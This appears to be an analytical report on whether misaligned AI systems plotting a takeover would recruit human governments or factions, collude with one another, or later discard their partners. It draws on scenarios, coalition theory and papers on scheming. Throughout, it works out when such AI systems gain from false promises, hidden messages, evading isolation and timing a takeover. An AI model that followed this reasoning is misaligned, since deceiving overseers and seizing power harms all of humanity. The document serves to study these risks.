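A counter-offer like this would change the game between the two lagging countries by making refusal worth more, even if a rival accepted. It would also give governments with no intention of helping a rogue AI a reason to seem willing, since they might get more computing power from the United States that way.

The governments that run Agent-4 fall somewhere between junior partners and unwitting helpers. They know which system they are dealing with and expect something in return, but they don't know that it is considering a takeover.

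Even with the recruits' help, the AI systems give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over. They settle with the American AI instead, leaving it the Earth and taking three quarters of the rest of the universe. The recruits have improved the AI systems' *disagreement point*, which is what they would have if bargaining failed. So AI systems might want human partners even when the coalition could not win, because the partners would make the AI systems too dangerous to ignore.

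The scenario also contains an argument against relying on human recruits. AI Futures Project counts human support as an advantage for AI systems that share people's goals, provided people can identify those systems. The United States has far more computing power than Agent-4's hosts, and its support lets the American AI overtake Agent-4. Factions with the most resources may generally have the least reason to risk a new order. If so, AI systems could recruit many governments and still face the stronger part of humanity.

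A scenario shows only what its author thinks governments would do. Kokotajlo, who is part of the project, wrote in a comment published with the scenario that events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's war games.

### What division does to the human side

A faction that joins an AI coalition leaves the rest of humanity weaker and less united, even if it adds little to the coalition. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model mathematically how disunity affects people who face a common threat. They designed the model for a conflict between a movement to stop AI from replacing human workers and the companies and people promoting that replacement, so applying it to an AI takeover extends it beyond its original purpose.

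In the model, two sides fight over a line of battlefields. The human side consists of *m* parts and its opponent of *n* parts. Whoever wins a battle pushes the front one place into the other's territory, so the human side loses once it has fallen *m* places behind, and wins once it is *n* places ahead. If the opponent's total strength is *s* times the human side's, and both sides divide their strength equally among their parts, the human side's odds in any one battle are *n* to *sm*. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

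(1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*) / (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*)),

or *m*/(*m*+*n*) when *sm* equals *n*.

Against an undivided opponent twice as strong, a united human side fights a single battle at odds of 1 to 2 and wins 33% of the time. If it splits into two parts, only half its strength takes part in each battle, and the odds fall to 1 to 4. A first defeat no longer ends the conflict, because the second part can recover the lost ground, but the human side's overall chance of winning drops to 24%, or to 17% with three parts.

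A divided side can survive more defeats but is weaker in every battle. Park and Tegmark proved that against a sufficiently strong opponent the weakness matters more, so complete unity is best. Against a much weaker opponent, division can help slightly. If the opponent has 0.4 times the human side's strength, their formula gives humans a 74% chance of winning when split in two and 71% when united.

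A faction that joins the AI systems hurts the remaining human side more than one that fights separately, because it adds its strength to the AI side. The table applies the formula to a human side of two equal halves facing undivided AI systems, and shows the chance that the people still resisting will win.

| What the second half does | AI systems twice as strong as all people | AI systems half as strong as all people |
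|---|---|---|
| Fights alongside the first half | 33% | 67% |
| Fights separately | 24% | 67% |
| Stays out | 20% | 50% |
| Joins the AI systems | 17% | 33% |

If the AI systems are twice as strong, getting the second half to switch sides improves their chances by only 7 percentage points over letting it fight separately. They might do nearly as well by spreading distrust, without having to share anything. If they are half as strong, distrust alone gains them nothing, and they would need the second half as a partner to become the favorites. In the model, weaker AI systems therefore have more reason to recruit. That fits the middle range of power, although real factions would rarely be so large.

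Park and Tegmark also modeled when people would unite. Every member must give something up at the start, and any member can veto unity. Going from two parts to one raises the chance of victory from 24% to 33%, so a member will agree only if it values victory at more than about ten times what it gives up. Members may refuse if they care little about the future, or if they think the opponent is too weak to need a united response or too strong for one to help.

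They called a member "collaborationist" if it believed the opponent's victory would leave it better off. A faction that trusted an AI system's promise would fit this definition. Such a member would veto unity even if unity required no sacrifice. It would do so whether or not its belief was true, so a false promise could divide people as effectively as an honest one.

The veto probably makes human unity look more fragile than it is. If one government joined the AI systems, other countries could still form an alliance without it, though a weaker one. Park and Tegmark's military examples also don't involve recruitment. In his first Italian campaign, for instance, Napoleon faced a larger combined force and beat the Piedmontese and then the Austrians, but neither army changed sides to help him.

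### When AI systems would need fewer partners, or none

Shulman told Patel that AI systems which could make their allies stronger would need fewer of them. In the four-party example, the AI systems begin with 48 units and everyone else has 52. If the AI systems could double an ally's strength, a faction with only 1.5 units would be enough, because together they would have 51 units against 50.5. Many more factions could fill that role, so each would have less power to demand good terms, but the AI systems would still need one of them. Shulman also thought that an ally might quickly become too dangerous for others to attack, which would make accepting the offer safer, at least with respect to the ally's human enemies.

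His other limit could remove the need for partners. AI systems that had secretly escaped human control could wait while people built more computers, factories and robots, then take over once the machines were ready. The builders would think they were serving their companies or defending their countries. Governments afraid of falling behind might speed up the construction, so the rivalry that could lead a country to accept a rogue AI's offer might also make that offer unnecessary.

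AI systems that wait risk being discovered by people, or replaced by a later generation that wants something else. Shulman told Patel that AI systems might also compete over when to act, with some preferring an earlier takeover to being replaced. These systems are the most likely to want human partners, because they would have to act before people had built what they needed.

Recruiting openly would also reveal the plot, and any government that received an offer could warn the others. The more governments the AI systems approached, the more likely a warning would be. AI systems that people still trusted would therefore have good reason not to make offers. Once exposed, they would have less to lose by asking for help. Agent-4 makes its offer only after the American government has shut it down, while a rival system is catching up. The case for recruitment is strongest for AI systems in that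 position, which are too weak to win alone and cannot wait.

Even then, AI systems might prefer to seek help from each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of artificial superintelligence, offers a different model of conquest from Kokotajlo's: the Scramble for Africa, in which several European states with superior technology divided the continent by negotiation. AI systems that could agree on their shares in the same way would have less reason to compete for human partners.

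## The case that AI systems would ally only with one another

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) considered a world shared by humanity and twenty superintelligences, systems far more capable than any person, with different goals. He thought the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. "Coordination schemes between superintelligences are not things that humans can participate in," he wrote, for example because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. AI systems with different goals would have no loyalty to one another, however, and they would have to divide whatever they won.

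Yudkowsky made this claim in a single sentence, but the next item on his list shows how such cooperation might work. Suppose people ask one AI system to design tiny machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer may not know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has good reason to approve them. Yudkowsky thought no human-level intelligence could verify such a commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this new system will divide the universe between them.

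All of this assumes that AI systems can reason about one another's code, or at least about what it probably contains. Moderately powerful systems might not be able to. Their strength could come from their numbers, their speed or the weapons they control, and they might understand one another only slightly better than people understand them.

### An argument from ordinary collusion

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion through more familiar comparisons. In its scenario, several AGIs of similar ability will soon become superintelligent. Nobody has ensured that they share human goals, so people try to play them off against each other, for instance by having each supervise another. People hope that AI systems with no loyalty to each other will betray each other at least as often as they betray humans.

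The essay first explains how AI systems might conspire without communicating. Poor reasoners go wrong in different ways, so reasoners should think more alike as they improve. Each superintelligence could therefore predict the others by examining its own reasoning. It would know that if it decided to conspire and share the gains honestly, the others would decide the same. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give matching alibis under separate questioning. Humans would be in the position of a third suspect, whom neither criminal knows well and who looks like a liar because his story differs, although the other two had nothing against him.

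AI systems that could specify their own goals exactly could also build a successor whose goals were a weighted combination of theirs and give it all their resources. People who had not learned to specify human goals could not tell whether the successor had those goals. One of the AI systems could teach people how to check, but it would have no reason to share the gains with them too. The author admits that each system might try to tamper with the successor to favor itself, but expects superintelligences to handle this problem at least as well as countries that sign treaties.

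AI systems might also hide messages in ordinary text or computer code. People could reward a system for reporting such messages, but the first message it found might contain a convincing argument for joining the conspiracy.

The author thinks these possibilities are plausible but unnecessary to the argument. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more often than they can with the weak. Each round of talks gives the powerful another chance to protect their interests without the weak present.

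In the essay's main illustration, two rival industrial nations want to colonize a tribe's land. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the tribe asks for little. But the two nations meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe, and the favored nation hints at the tribe's plans in order to win a minor dispute with its rival. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work, and eventually makes a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match. The two nations then join forces against the tribe.

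The tribe loses because its rival outbids it, so the result depends on what the tribe has to sell. If the tribe were the only group that could run the region's power stations, no counter-offer from the other nation could replace what it offered. The story is a good reason to expect people to bargain badly with AI systems, but it doesn't show that AI systems would refuse to bargain with them.

One reader objected that the colonial powers fought each other around the world, with local peoples taking different sides. The author asked how often the colonized ended up better off. The reader answered that outcomes varied, that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that their choices of ally probably mattered. The objection succeeds on the narrower question of whether the stronger side would take local allies at all, because even the allies that fared badly had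 been recruited.

### Whether AI systems could trust one another

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He also considers how AI systems with different goals might cooperate when they could not easily hold each other to a bargain. In one of his examples, a model hides a weakness in some code so that a later model can escape through it, hoping that the later model will take over and return the favor. But by the time the later model escapes, the earlier one may have no way to make it do so.

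Cooperation could still work if the earlier model were very good at predicting whether the later one would reciprocate. The later model would have to understand that it was helped only because the earlier one predicted it would reciprocate, and do so for that reason. Both models would need to make decisions in an unusual way, since an ordinary bargainer would see no point in returning a favor it had already received.

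Inspecting code directly would require less trust, but Carlsmith identified three things that Yudkowsky's staple and paperclip systems would need if they resembled the neural networks of 2023. The designer must be able to change its own weights to bind itself. The checker must understand neural networks well enough to confirm the change. And the AI systems would probably have to keep that understanding secret from people. Carlsmith thought the first two were strong assumptions for systems only somewhat more capable than humans. Even a successful inspection might not be enough, because the designer could keep an unmodified copy of itself elsewhere.

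He thought Yudkowsky had assumed too quickly that all the AI systems that mattered would unite against humans, who begin with most of the world's power. Still, coordination between AI systems was one of the alternative routes to scheming that worried him most, and he expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

Another of his main worries was that AI systems might have goals so similar that they would not need to bargain. A model from one company might have much the same goals as a similarly trained model from another, or at least goals closer to that model's than to people's. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would be using similar methods and data. But Carlsmith noted that differences in training might push AI systems' goals further apart than human goals usually are. He considered loyalty to AI as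 a group speculative, because it would be a very specific goal and he saw no strong reason to expect training to produce it.

An AI system might prefer a human partner to another AI system because the human partner would be less of a threat after victory. Either partner could reveal the plot beforehand. Afterwards, another AI system might still be strong enough to seize the winnings, while a human faction probably would not be.

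Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that unaided humans cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither enforce it nor check that it is sound. If they asked the superintelligence for tools to check the deal, it would rig the tools. He concluded that it would betray people once they were no longer useful. This is a good reason for people to refuse an offer, but not for a superintelligence to withhold one. It may even prefer partners who cannot detect a false promise.

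### Faster and more private communication

While people are still watching them, AI systems may be no better at talking to each other than to people. Davidson thought they would at best be equally good at both, which would give neither kind of alliance an advantage. That seems right for systems limited to ordinary language under supervision. It becomes less likely once they can exchange long proposals in seconds or send messages that no person can detect.

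Another reader of *A Common-Sense Case* thought ordinary software engineering might prevent such exchanges. A company could run an AI system as a service that handles one request and then loses all memory of it. The system would have no information about who sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and no spare computing time to model what other AI systems might do. The reader did not claim this was foolproof.

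Such a design would make conspiracy much harder, but it would not suit AI agents that need memory for long tasks. Attempts to isolate agents can also fail. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages in July 2026. Those agents all came from one company, so the incident is better evidence that AI systems can find a way to communicate than that systems with different goals would use it to form an alliance.

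Privacy may matter more than speed. A human faction can't negotiate in milliseconds, but it could hire experts and take weeks to study an offer. Each expert, however, would be another person who could warn the rest of humanity.

### A shared interest in ending human control

Two AI systems that each want all the world's resources have a reason to cooperate if people are otherwise likely to shut both of them down. Whatever one gets the other loses, but each would rather have half of everything than nothing. This is true even if their goals are not similar.

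The same reasoning can favor an alliance with people. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a commenter called GideonF imagined three misaligned AI systems, one of which could use humanity's resources to defeat the other two. Humanity could reward it with 80% of all reachable resources in space, whereas an equal division among the AI systems would give it a third. If an alliance of all three had a 90% chance of winning, each could expect 30% of the total. Humanity's offer would be worth more if the AI had a greater than 37.5% chance of receiving the promised 80%.

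AI systems that partly shared human goals would complicate matters further. One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* expected them to gather around humanity and the misaligned systems to form an opposing coalition out of necessity, as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. The misaligned systems would then face other AI systems as well as people, so they would need human recruits more than if every AI system were on their side.

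AI systems with a common interest in escaping human control could therefore ally with one another, but that interest alone doesn't make such an alliance their best choice. Their preference depends on what each potential ally asks for and how likely it is to keep the agreement.

### Why one of them might inform on the rest

Davidson thought it too pessimistic to assume that AI systems would make deals only with each other, because a single misaligned system that sided with people could expose all the others. People could also openly offer such a system terms.

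Large conspiracies would be especially vulnerable to informers. If each of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences independently had a 2% chance of informing, the chance that at least one did would be 33%. For the group to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. The risk would be lower if they all reasoned alike, because their decisions would no longer be independent. But good reasoners in different positions can make different choices. A system that people were about to replace might see more to gain from informing than one they planned to keep.

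Finnveden replied to Kokotajlo's post that he favored offering deals to AI systems but did not think this would reliably prevent a takeover by systems that were far smarter than people, widely deployed and hungry for resources. He expected such systems to find a way to communicate, and he thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large percentage of all future resources. Once AI systems became capable enough, he thought, people would probably be unable to judge arguments about which systems were misaligned, so an informer might fail to convince anyone.

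Davidson thought that people were in some ways better placed than AI systems to make credible offers, because they could rely on legal institutions they were committed to upholding. AI systems plotting a takeover would be planning to lie and break the law, which would give them reason to doubt each other's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law. But he acknowledged that superintelligent AI systems might have ways of binding themselves to their promises that people did not know about or would refuse to use.

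The offer might not have to be large, because some AI systems might care much less about additional resources once they had a modest amount. A few people might be able to provide that amount without the consent of all humanity. Davidson also thought that an informer's evidence could be simple, such as proof that another system had tried to copy its weights out of a company's computers. AI systems could avoid leaving such evidence by using only very complicated plots, but this would limit what they could do.

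Finnveden thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would make a credible offer of a large percentage, even if it could prevent a takeover. He thought AI systems might bungle their deals too, but that developers would keep making them smarter until the systems no longer did. He also expected AI systems to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they would not depend on promises. He would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that this was very difficult.

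His reply is convincing for AI systems that always want more. Such a system with a 60% chance of getting a third of everything can expect 20% on average, so it would turn down a guaranteed 1%. But a system with the same odds that would be 95% as satisfied with 1% as with a third should accept an offer of 1% if it thought people were at least 64% likely to honor it. A conspiracy that included one such system would be at risk even if all the others were insatiable. Finnveden also made clear that his estimate of what people would do was an intuition, and people who took the danger seriously could act differently than he expected.

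Davidson's point about legal institutions does not apply to people who want to join a takeover, because a government that secretly helped misaligned AI systems could hardly ask a court to enforce the bargain. But the government would receive a share of the future rather than offer one, so Finnveden's doubts about human generosity would not count against it as a partner. It could inform on the AI systems too, though, and that would count against it.

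An AI system left out of a takeover plot might work out for itself that a takeover was possible and inform on the conspirators, so they might include it even if they did not need its strength. A human faction unaware of the plot could reveal nothing until the AI systems approached it. Fear of disclosure could therefore favor an alliance that excludes humans but includes more AI systems than Riker's size principle would predict.

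### What a human partner would have to add

A simple calculation shows when the risk would be worth taking. Let *p* be the AI systems' chance of winning without a human partner and *q* their chance with one. They promise the partner a share *s* of the winnings, and there is a chance *d* that approaching it leads to disclosure, which for simplicity ruins the whole plan. If the AI systems value winnings in proportion to their size, they should approach the partner only if

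(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*q* > *p*.

The table applies this to a partner that would halve the AI systems' chance of failure in return for a tenth of the winnings. The last two columns give the highest risk of disclosure that the AI systems should accept, depending on whether they intend to hand over that share.

| Chance of winning alone | Chance with the partner | Highest acceptable risk if they will pay | Highest acceptable risk if they will not |
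|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| 90% | 95% | none | 5% |

Weak AI systems should accept a large risk of exposure, because they would probably lose anyway. Systems that already have an 80% chance of winning should approach a partner they intend to give its promised share only if they are almost certain it will stay silent. At 90%, the partner's help would not be worth that share even if it were certain to keep the secret.

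Recruiting people is more attractive in every row if the AI systems are dishonest. Anyone who argues that misaligned AI systems would exclude people to keep the winnings for themselves must therefore explain why the systems would not promise a share and then withhold it. AI systems that cared little about the last tenth of the world's resources would also accept the risks in the final column, even if they meant to hand over the promised share.

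Once people have discovered the plot, *d* falls to zero, and even AI systems with a 50% chance of winning alone should accept the partner and give it something in return.

### When people would be left out from the start

AI systems would not need human partners if they could win without them, as the two at stage 2 of the earlier four-party example could. Even if only people could run the power stations, the AI systems might deceive them into doing it. In Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker, the people who built the machines would presumably be unwitting helpers, with no claim on either half of the universe.

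If the AI systems could not win without willing human help, excluding people would mean giving up or waiting. If human help merely improved their odds, they should exclude people only if every available partner would do more harm than good. A great power might demand too much and a large movement might be unable to keep a secret, but a small company with a useful factory might avoid both problems.

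The AI systems would also have to trust each other enough not to want human allies of their own. An AI system that expected trouble with its partners after the takeover might secretly recruit a country as insurance against them. Its partners might then try to recruit countries too, even if they had all agreed to leave people out.

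## The case that human partners would be dropped once unneeded

An AI system could sincerely promise a country a share of the world and still break the promise later, even if its goals stayed the same. Once it grew strong enough that the country's help no longer made a difference, any factory it left to the country would be one it could not use itself, with nothing useful in return. Proof that the AI system was sincere when it made the offer would therefore be weak evidence that it would keep its promise.

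This is the commitment problem that Christia described among allies in civil wars, and it is worst when one party is growing stronger and the other weaker. Both might gain from a lasting agreement, but the weakening party knows that the other will later be able to demand better terms.

### Promises from a partner that is growing stronger

The philosopher Simon Goldstein studies this problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a stock of resources and fighting would destroy part of it. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the stock. Each can then expect 40% of the original stock from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. On this account, wars happen mainly because the sides disagree about who would win or because one cannot trust the other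 to keep to the division.

When power is about to shift, even a generous offer can fail to prevent a war. Suppose people and AI systems must divide the world's output this year and in each of the next ten years, and that whoever wins a war now keeps all of it, minus the fifth that the war destroys. At even odds, fighting now is worth 4.4 years of output to people. If they wait a year, their chance of winning drops to 10%, and the AI systems will then accept no less than 72% of each year's output. That leaves people at most 28% a year for ten years, or 2.8 years of output. Even if the AI systems gave them everything this year, people would end up with only 3.8, so they do better by fighting now. A promise of a fixed 45% a year would give people 4.95 and the AI systems 6.05, which is more than either can expect from war, so they fight only because the AI systems cannot bind themselves to that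 promise.

Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power in this way because they improve with more data and computing power, sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. He worries most about sudden gains. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that rational rivals can often adjust their bargains to a gradual change, but they have no time to adjust to a sudden one. In the earlier four-party example, the human faction F loses all its leverage at once when the two AI systems' combined strength passes 50 units.

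Goldstein was considering a conflict between AI and humanity, but a junior partner is in much the same position toward its own allies. It might desert them while its help still matters, as Malik deserted the Taliban.

Some bargains are unstable because carrying them out changes who is stronger. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights. Holding this high ground would give either side a decisive advantage, so a compromise over its control was very hard to reach. He expects similar trouble over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch for them.

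A junior partner's contribution can also make that partner less necessary. If a country builds robots for its AI partners, each shipment reduces their need for the country's workers. The country could try to protect itself by delivering slowly or by withholding a part that nobody else can make, but AI systems in a hurry would prefer a partner that did neither.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models of conflict don't apply to systems dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. He also mentions research suggesting that a rising power that profits from trade has less reason to demand new terms. A human partner's safety may therefore depend on how long the AI systems gain from dealing with it.

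### How much an indifferent AI system would pay

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, offers a way to calculate this. His model divides one unit of resources between people, who get a share *x*, and an AI system, which keeps the rest. The AI system is fully productive only if people get at least *x̄*, the share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Below that share, it produces only a fraction *θ* of its full output. This fraction, its *independence*, runs from 0, when it can produce nothing without people, to 1, when it does not need them.

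Mohseni compares what people get from bargaining with an AI system to two benchmarks. The first is the *pre-AI baseline*, which is how well off they were when they had all the resources but used them less productively. The second is their disagreement point, which is how well off they would be if bargaining failed. It can be much lower than the baseline, because the AI system might then attack them or outbid them for land and energy. Bargaining only guarantees people their disagreement point, so they could accept a peaceful deal and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

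Suppose the AI system does not care about people at all. If it pays them enough to keep them working, it produces in proportion to the share it keeps, 1 − *x*. If it pays them nothing, it produces in proportion to *θ*. It gains from paying them only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will never pay more than 1 − *θ*. People need more than some share *x*ₕ to be better off than before AI. Both sides can therefore do better than their baselines only if

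*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

AI makes people easier to satisfy by making the resources they hold more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for his computations, if AI has made resources ten times as productive, people need one tenth of them to regain their old standard of living. If keeping people at work takes only 5%, the larger requirement is 10%, and exchange can be enough only while independence is below 0.9. At an independence of 0.6, any human share between 10% and 40% leaves both sides better off. At 0.95, the AI system would give up at most 5%, half of what people need.

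Higher productivity helps only up to a point. If resources became a hundred times as productive, people could regain their baseline with 1% of them, but the AI system would still have to use 5% to keep people working, so the limit would rise only to 0.95. At full independence, no amount of productivity is enough, because an indifferent AI system loses whatever it leaves to people.

Below the limit, a deal that is good for people is possible, but they may not get one. An AI system with overwhelming bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working, or to keep them from preferring a breakdown. In the example with ten times the productivity and a working share of 5%, people would then have about 62% of their pre-AI welfare, provided a breakdown would leave them at least 38% below their pre-AI level. This would hold even if the AI system could produce nothing without them.

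Mohseni also computed a path on which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People needed a third of the resources on that path, so exchange could in principle have protected them until the AI's independence reached 0.67, yet they fell below their baseline at only about 0.34. The path is an illustration with parameters he chose, but it suggests that a human partner could start losing out long before the AI systems could replace it.

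Mohseni treats the ability to hurt the AI systems as a second source of leverage, which could protect a partner they no longer needed. At an independence of 0.95, people who need a tenth of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than 5% of the AI system's potential output. He assumes that destroying a given share becomes harder as AI systems become more capable, since the same damage is a smaller part of a larger output. The AI system would also have a reason to disarm a partner it supported only out of fear, since it would be better off without that partner.

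In biology, a partner can be lost once it becomes dispensable. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring another way to do a job the mitochondrion had done. Mohseni also points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Human partners may differ from the horses, which had been promised nothing and could not have organized a revolt when the first tractors arrived.

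The model shows when an indifferent AI system would have no reason to keep providing for people. The claim that independence will rise as AI becomes more capable is an assumption. Most of the model treats humanity as one party, so applying it to a single faction is an extension. A faction might accept a lower standard of living than it had before if the rest of humanity was about to lose far more. An AI system might also keep providing for people if it cared somewhat about them or if doing so took few resources.

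### Interchangeable suppliers and bottlenecks

A human partner can demand less when others could take its place. Mohseni considers several identical human groups that can each supply something an AI system needs. Suppose two countries could both host its factories. Each had a welfare of 10 before AI and would fall to 4 if the AI system chose the other. If the first asks for 12, the second can ask for 11 and be chosen, so the first lowers its demand to 10. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets 4, the same as the loser.

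However badly the AI system needed factories, a region that held all the world's industry could still have no bargaining power if its governments competed to supply the system. If some countries would have less than others when left out, the chosen one gets at most the second-lowest of those amounts. For example, if three countries would be left with 2, 4 and 6, the AI system would recruit the first and give it no more than 4. The AI system is therefore most likely to recruit the faction that would be worst off if left out.

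If several AI systems competed for the same human partner, however, they could bid its share up to 1 − *θ*, the full value of its help, leaving the winner with no gain from the deal. That value would still shrink to nothing as the AI systems became independent.

A group that controls a bottleneck is in a far better position, because nobody can undercut it. Mohseni computed an example in which 5% of the population controls something the AI system cannot do without, such as computing and its supply chain. With resources ten times as productive, this elite stayed above its baseline until the AI system's independence reached 0.92, even though the system gave no weight to its welfare. Even at an independence of only 0.5, the other 95% could stay above their baseline only if the system gave great weight to human welfare.

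Much of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that ordinary people bargain less effectively and lose more when bargaining fails. When he gave ordinary people the elite's advantages, they needed no goodwill from the AI system at that level of independence. The result is still unfavorable for most prospective junior partners. A company that owned the only machines able to make advanced chips might keep its place for a long time, but a country that mainly offered workers would compete with every other country that could offer the same.

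Several factions could protect themselves by agreeing not to undercut one another. But each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the AIs, and factions willing to betray the rest of humanity might also betray one another.

### When the winners could turn on one another

Mohseni mostly treats the AI side as a single party, but an AI coalition might have several members that distrust one another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a struggle for power in which no promise is binding and a group that has eliminated its rivals can then eliminate some of its own members. The paper is about human regimes.

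In the simplest version of their model, any group with more than half of a coalition's strength can eliminate the other members. The survivors divide power in proportion to strength, so each member wants as few others to survive as possible. But members also consider what would happen next, so a coalition lasts only if no group within it could eliminate the rest and then last itself.

Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could eliminate the third, and Riker's size principle would favor the pair with 3 and 4. But once they had eliminated the strongest member, the one with 4 would hold more than half of the remaining strength of 7 and could eliminate the one with 3. The weaker member of any pair would be eliminated next, so it refuses to take part. The three stay together only because of this fear, not because they have promised to.

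This protection works only if no member is stronger than the other two combined. If the strongest member's strength grew from 5 to 8, it could eliminate the other two, whose combined strength is 7.

Acemoglu and his coauthors did not write about AI, but their rule can be applied to the earlier example with two AI systems (A1 and A2), the human faction (F) and the rest of humanity (R). The calculation is this report's own, and it again treats R as a single party. A party counts as "eliminated" if it loses all its power, even if it is not killed.

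At stage 1, A1 has 26 units of strength, A2 has 22, F has 12 and R has 40. R and F could win together, but R could then eliminate F, just as the stronger member of any other pair could eliminate the weaker. Only two winning coalitions would last: A1, A2 and F, with 60 units, and A1, A2 and R, with 88. A1 and A2 would each have a larger share of the smaller one, so the model selects it. Unlike simpler coalition theory, the model can determine which side F would join, because F and A2 together could resist A1 in the AI coalition, whereas F would face R alone on the human side.

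At stage 2, A1 has 31 units, A2 has 25, F has 10 and R has 34. The two AI systems can now win without F. The table lists every coalition of two or three parties that could win.

| Winning coalition at stage 2 | Combined strength | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 | 56 | No, A1 would eliminate A2 |
| A2 + R | 59 | No, R would eliminate A2 |
| A1 + R | 65 | No, R would eliminate A1 |
| A1 + A2 + F | 66 | Yes |
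| A2 + F + R | 69 | Yes |
| A1 + F + R | 75 | Yes |
| A1 + A2 + R | 90 | Yes |

The coalition in the model is again A1, A2 and F, although F is a dummy player at this stage and the AI systems don't need it to defeat R. A2 needs F for protection against A1, which has 31 units to A2's 25 and could otherwise eliminate it. Together, A2 and F have 35. F's leverage grows after R is defeated, because any two of the three winners can then beat the third. Its Shapley–Shubik index rises from zero to one third.

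An AI coalition might therefore keep a human partner for reasons other than labor or factories, but the partner would need some strength of its own. At stage 2, F must have at least 6 units to make up the difference between A1 and A2. If it had only 5 and R had the other 5, the coalition in the model would be A1, A2 and R, and F would be eliminated. A faction that supplied only legitimacy would be useless as a counterweight once there was no one left whose approval mattered.

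At stage 3, A1 has 52 units and everyone else together has 48. A1 rules alone, and A2 and F are both eliminated, so the human partner fares no worse than the AI partner in this respect.

The model holds each party's strength fixed, which makes F look safer than it would be. If its partners did not grow stronger, A1 would have to grow only from 31 units to more than 35 to be able to eliminate them both. The winners would also have to divide whatever R left behind. If R's 34 units survived the war and A1 captured 20 of them, A1 would have 51 units to its partners' combined 49, so A2 and F would have to monitor the division as closely as the war.

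In a follow-up paper on juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that members may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition. In the example, if R destroyed 4 of its 34 units at stage 2, a coalition of A2, F and R would have 65 units, one fewer than A1, A2 and F. The model would then select that coalition and leave A1 out, because humanity would have become a less threatening partner than the strongest AI system. Real estimates of strength are not accurate to within a few units, though, and a government that proposed to disarm during such a struggle would find it hard to justify the decision to its generals.

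AI systems might also be able to remove the danger they pose to each other. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally prevent betrayal through something like a corporate merger that combines hundreds of thousands of copies of the two systems into one interdependent organization. If A1 and A2 did this at stage 2, the merged system would have 56 units and would not need F.

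At stage 1 the same merger would backfire. The merged system would have 48 units, still too few to win alone, and F would no longer join it, because the merged system could eliminate F as soon as they had won. For the same reason, R would refuse the merged system and F would refuse R. In the model, all three would then have to coexist. AI systems that needed a human partner might therefore do better to stay divided, or at least look divided, until they had more than half of the world's strength.

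The follow-up paper compared regimes with weak and strong institutions. It found that the smallest winning coalition forms in democracies, as Riker had expected, but that the ruling coalition is larger in nondemocracies. It also found that the economist Gordon Tullock's reasoning that juntas tend to end in one-man rule holds when the members are sufficiently shortsighted. If A1 and A2 cared only about the next step, they would throw out F at once to divide its share, and without F there, A1 could then throw out A2.

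### Whether a faction would foresee its removal

The most serious objection to the idea that AI systems would recruit human partners and then drop them is that a faction can foresee this before it joins. If it expects to be dropped later, and the AI systems cannot win without its early help, it can refuse and stop the takeover. AI systems that would certainly betray their partners might therefore be unable to recruit any faction that thought ahead.

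Human leaders have long had to recruit followers who could see that they might be dropped once unneeded. Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) centers on whether supporters can trust a new leader. In his analysis, a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support. He can recruit more by gathering his supporters into a court that can bring him down if he cheats any of them. Myerson also cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that an authoritarian leader's vulnerability to his inner circle may be the main determinant of how long his regime lasts.

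An AI system could imitate such a leader by giving its human partners control of something it could not survive without, such as its power supply. But the partners would need to be sure that it had no other source of power. Mohseni points out that a device for enforcing an AI's promise has to bind a system that may later become smart enough to find a way around it. He expects such devices to work best if people set them up while they still have leverage.

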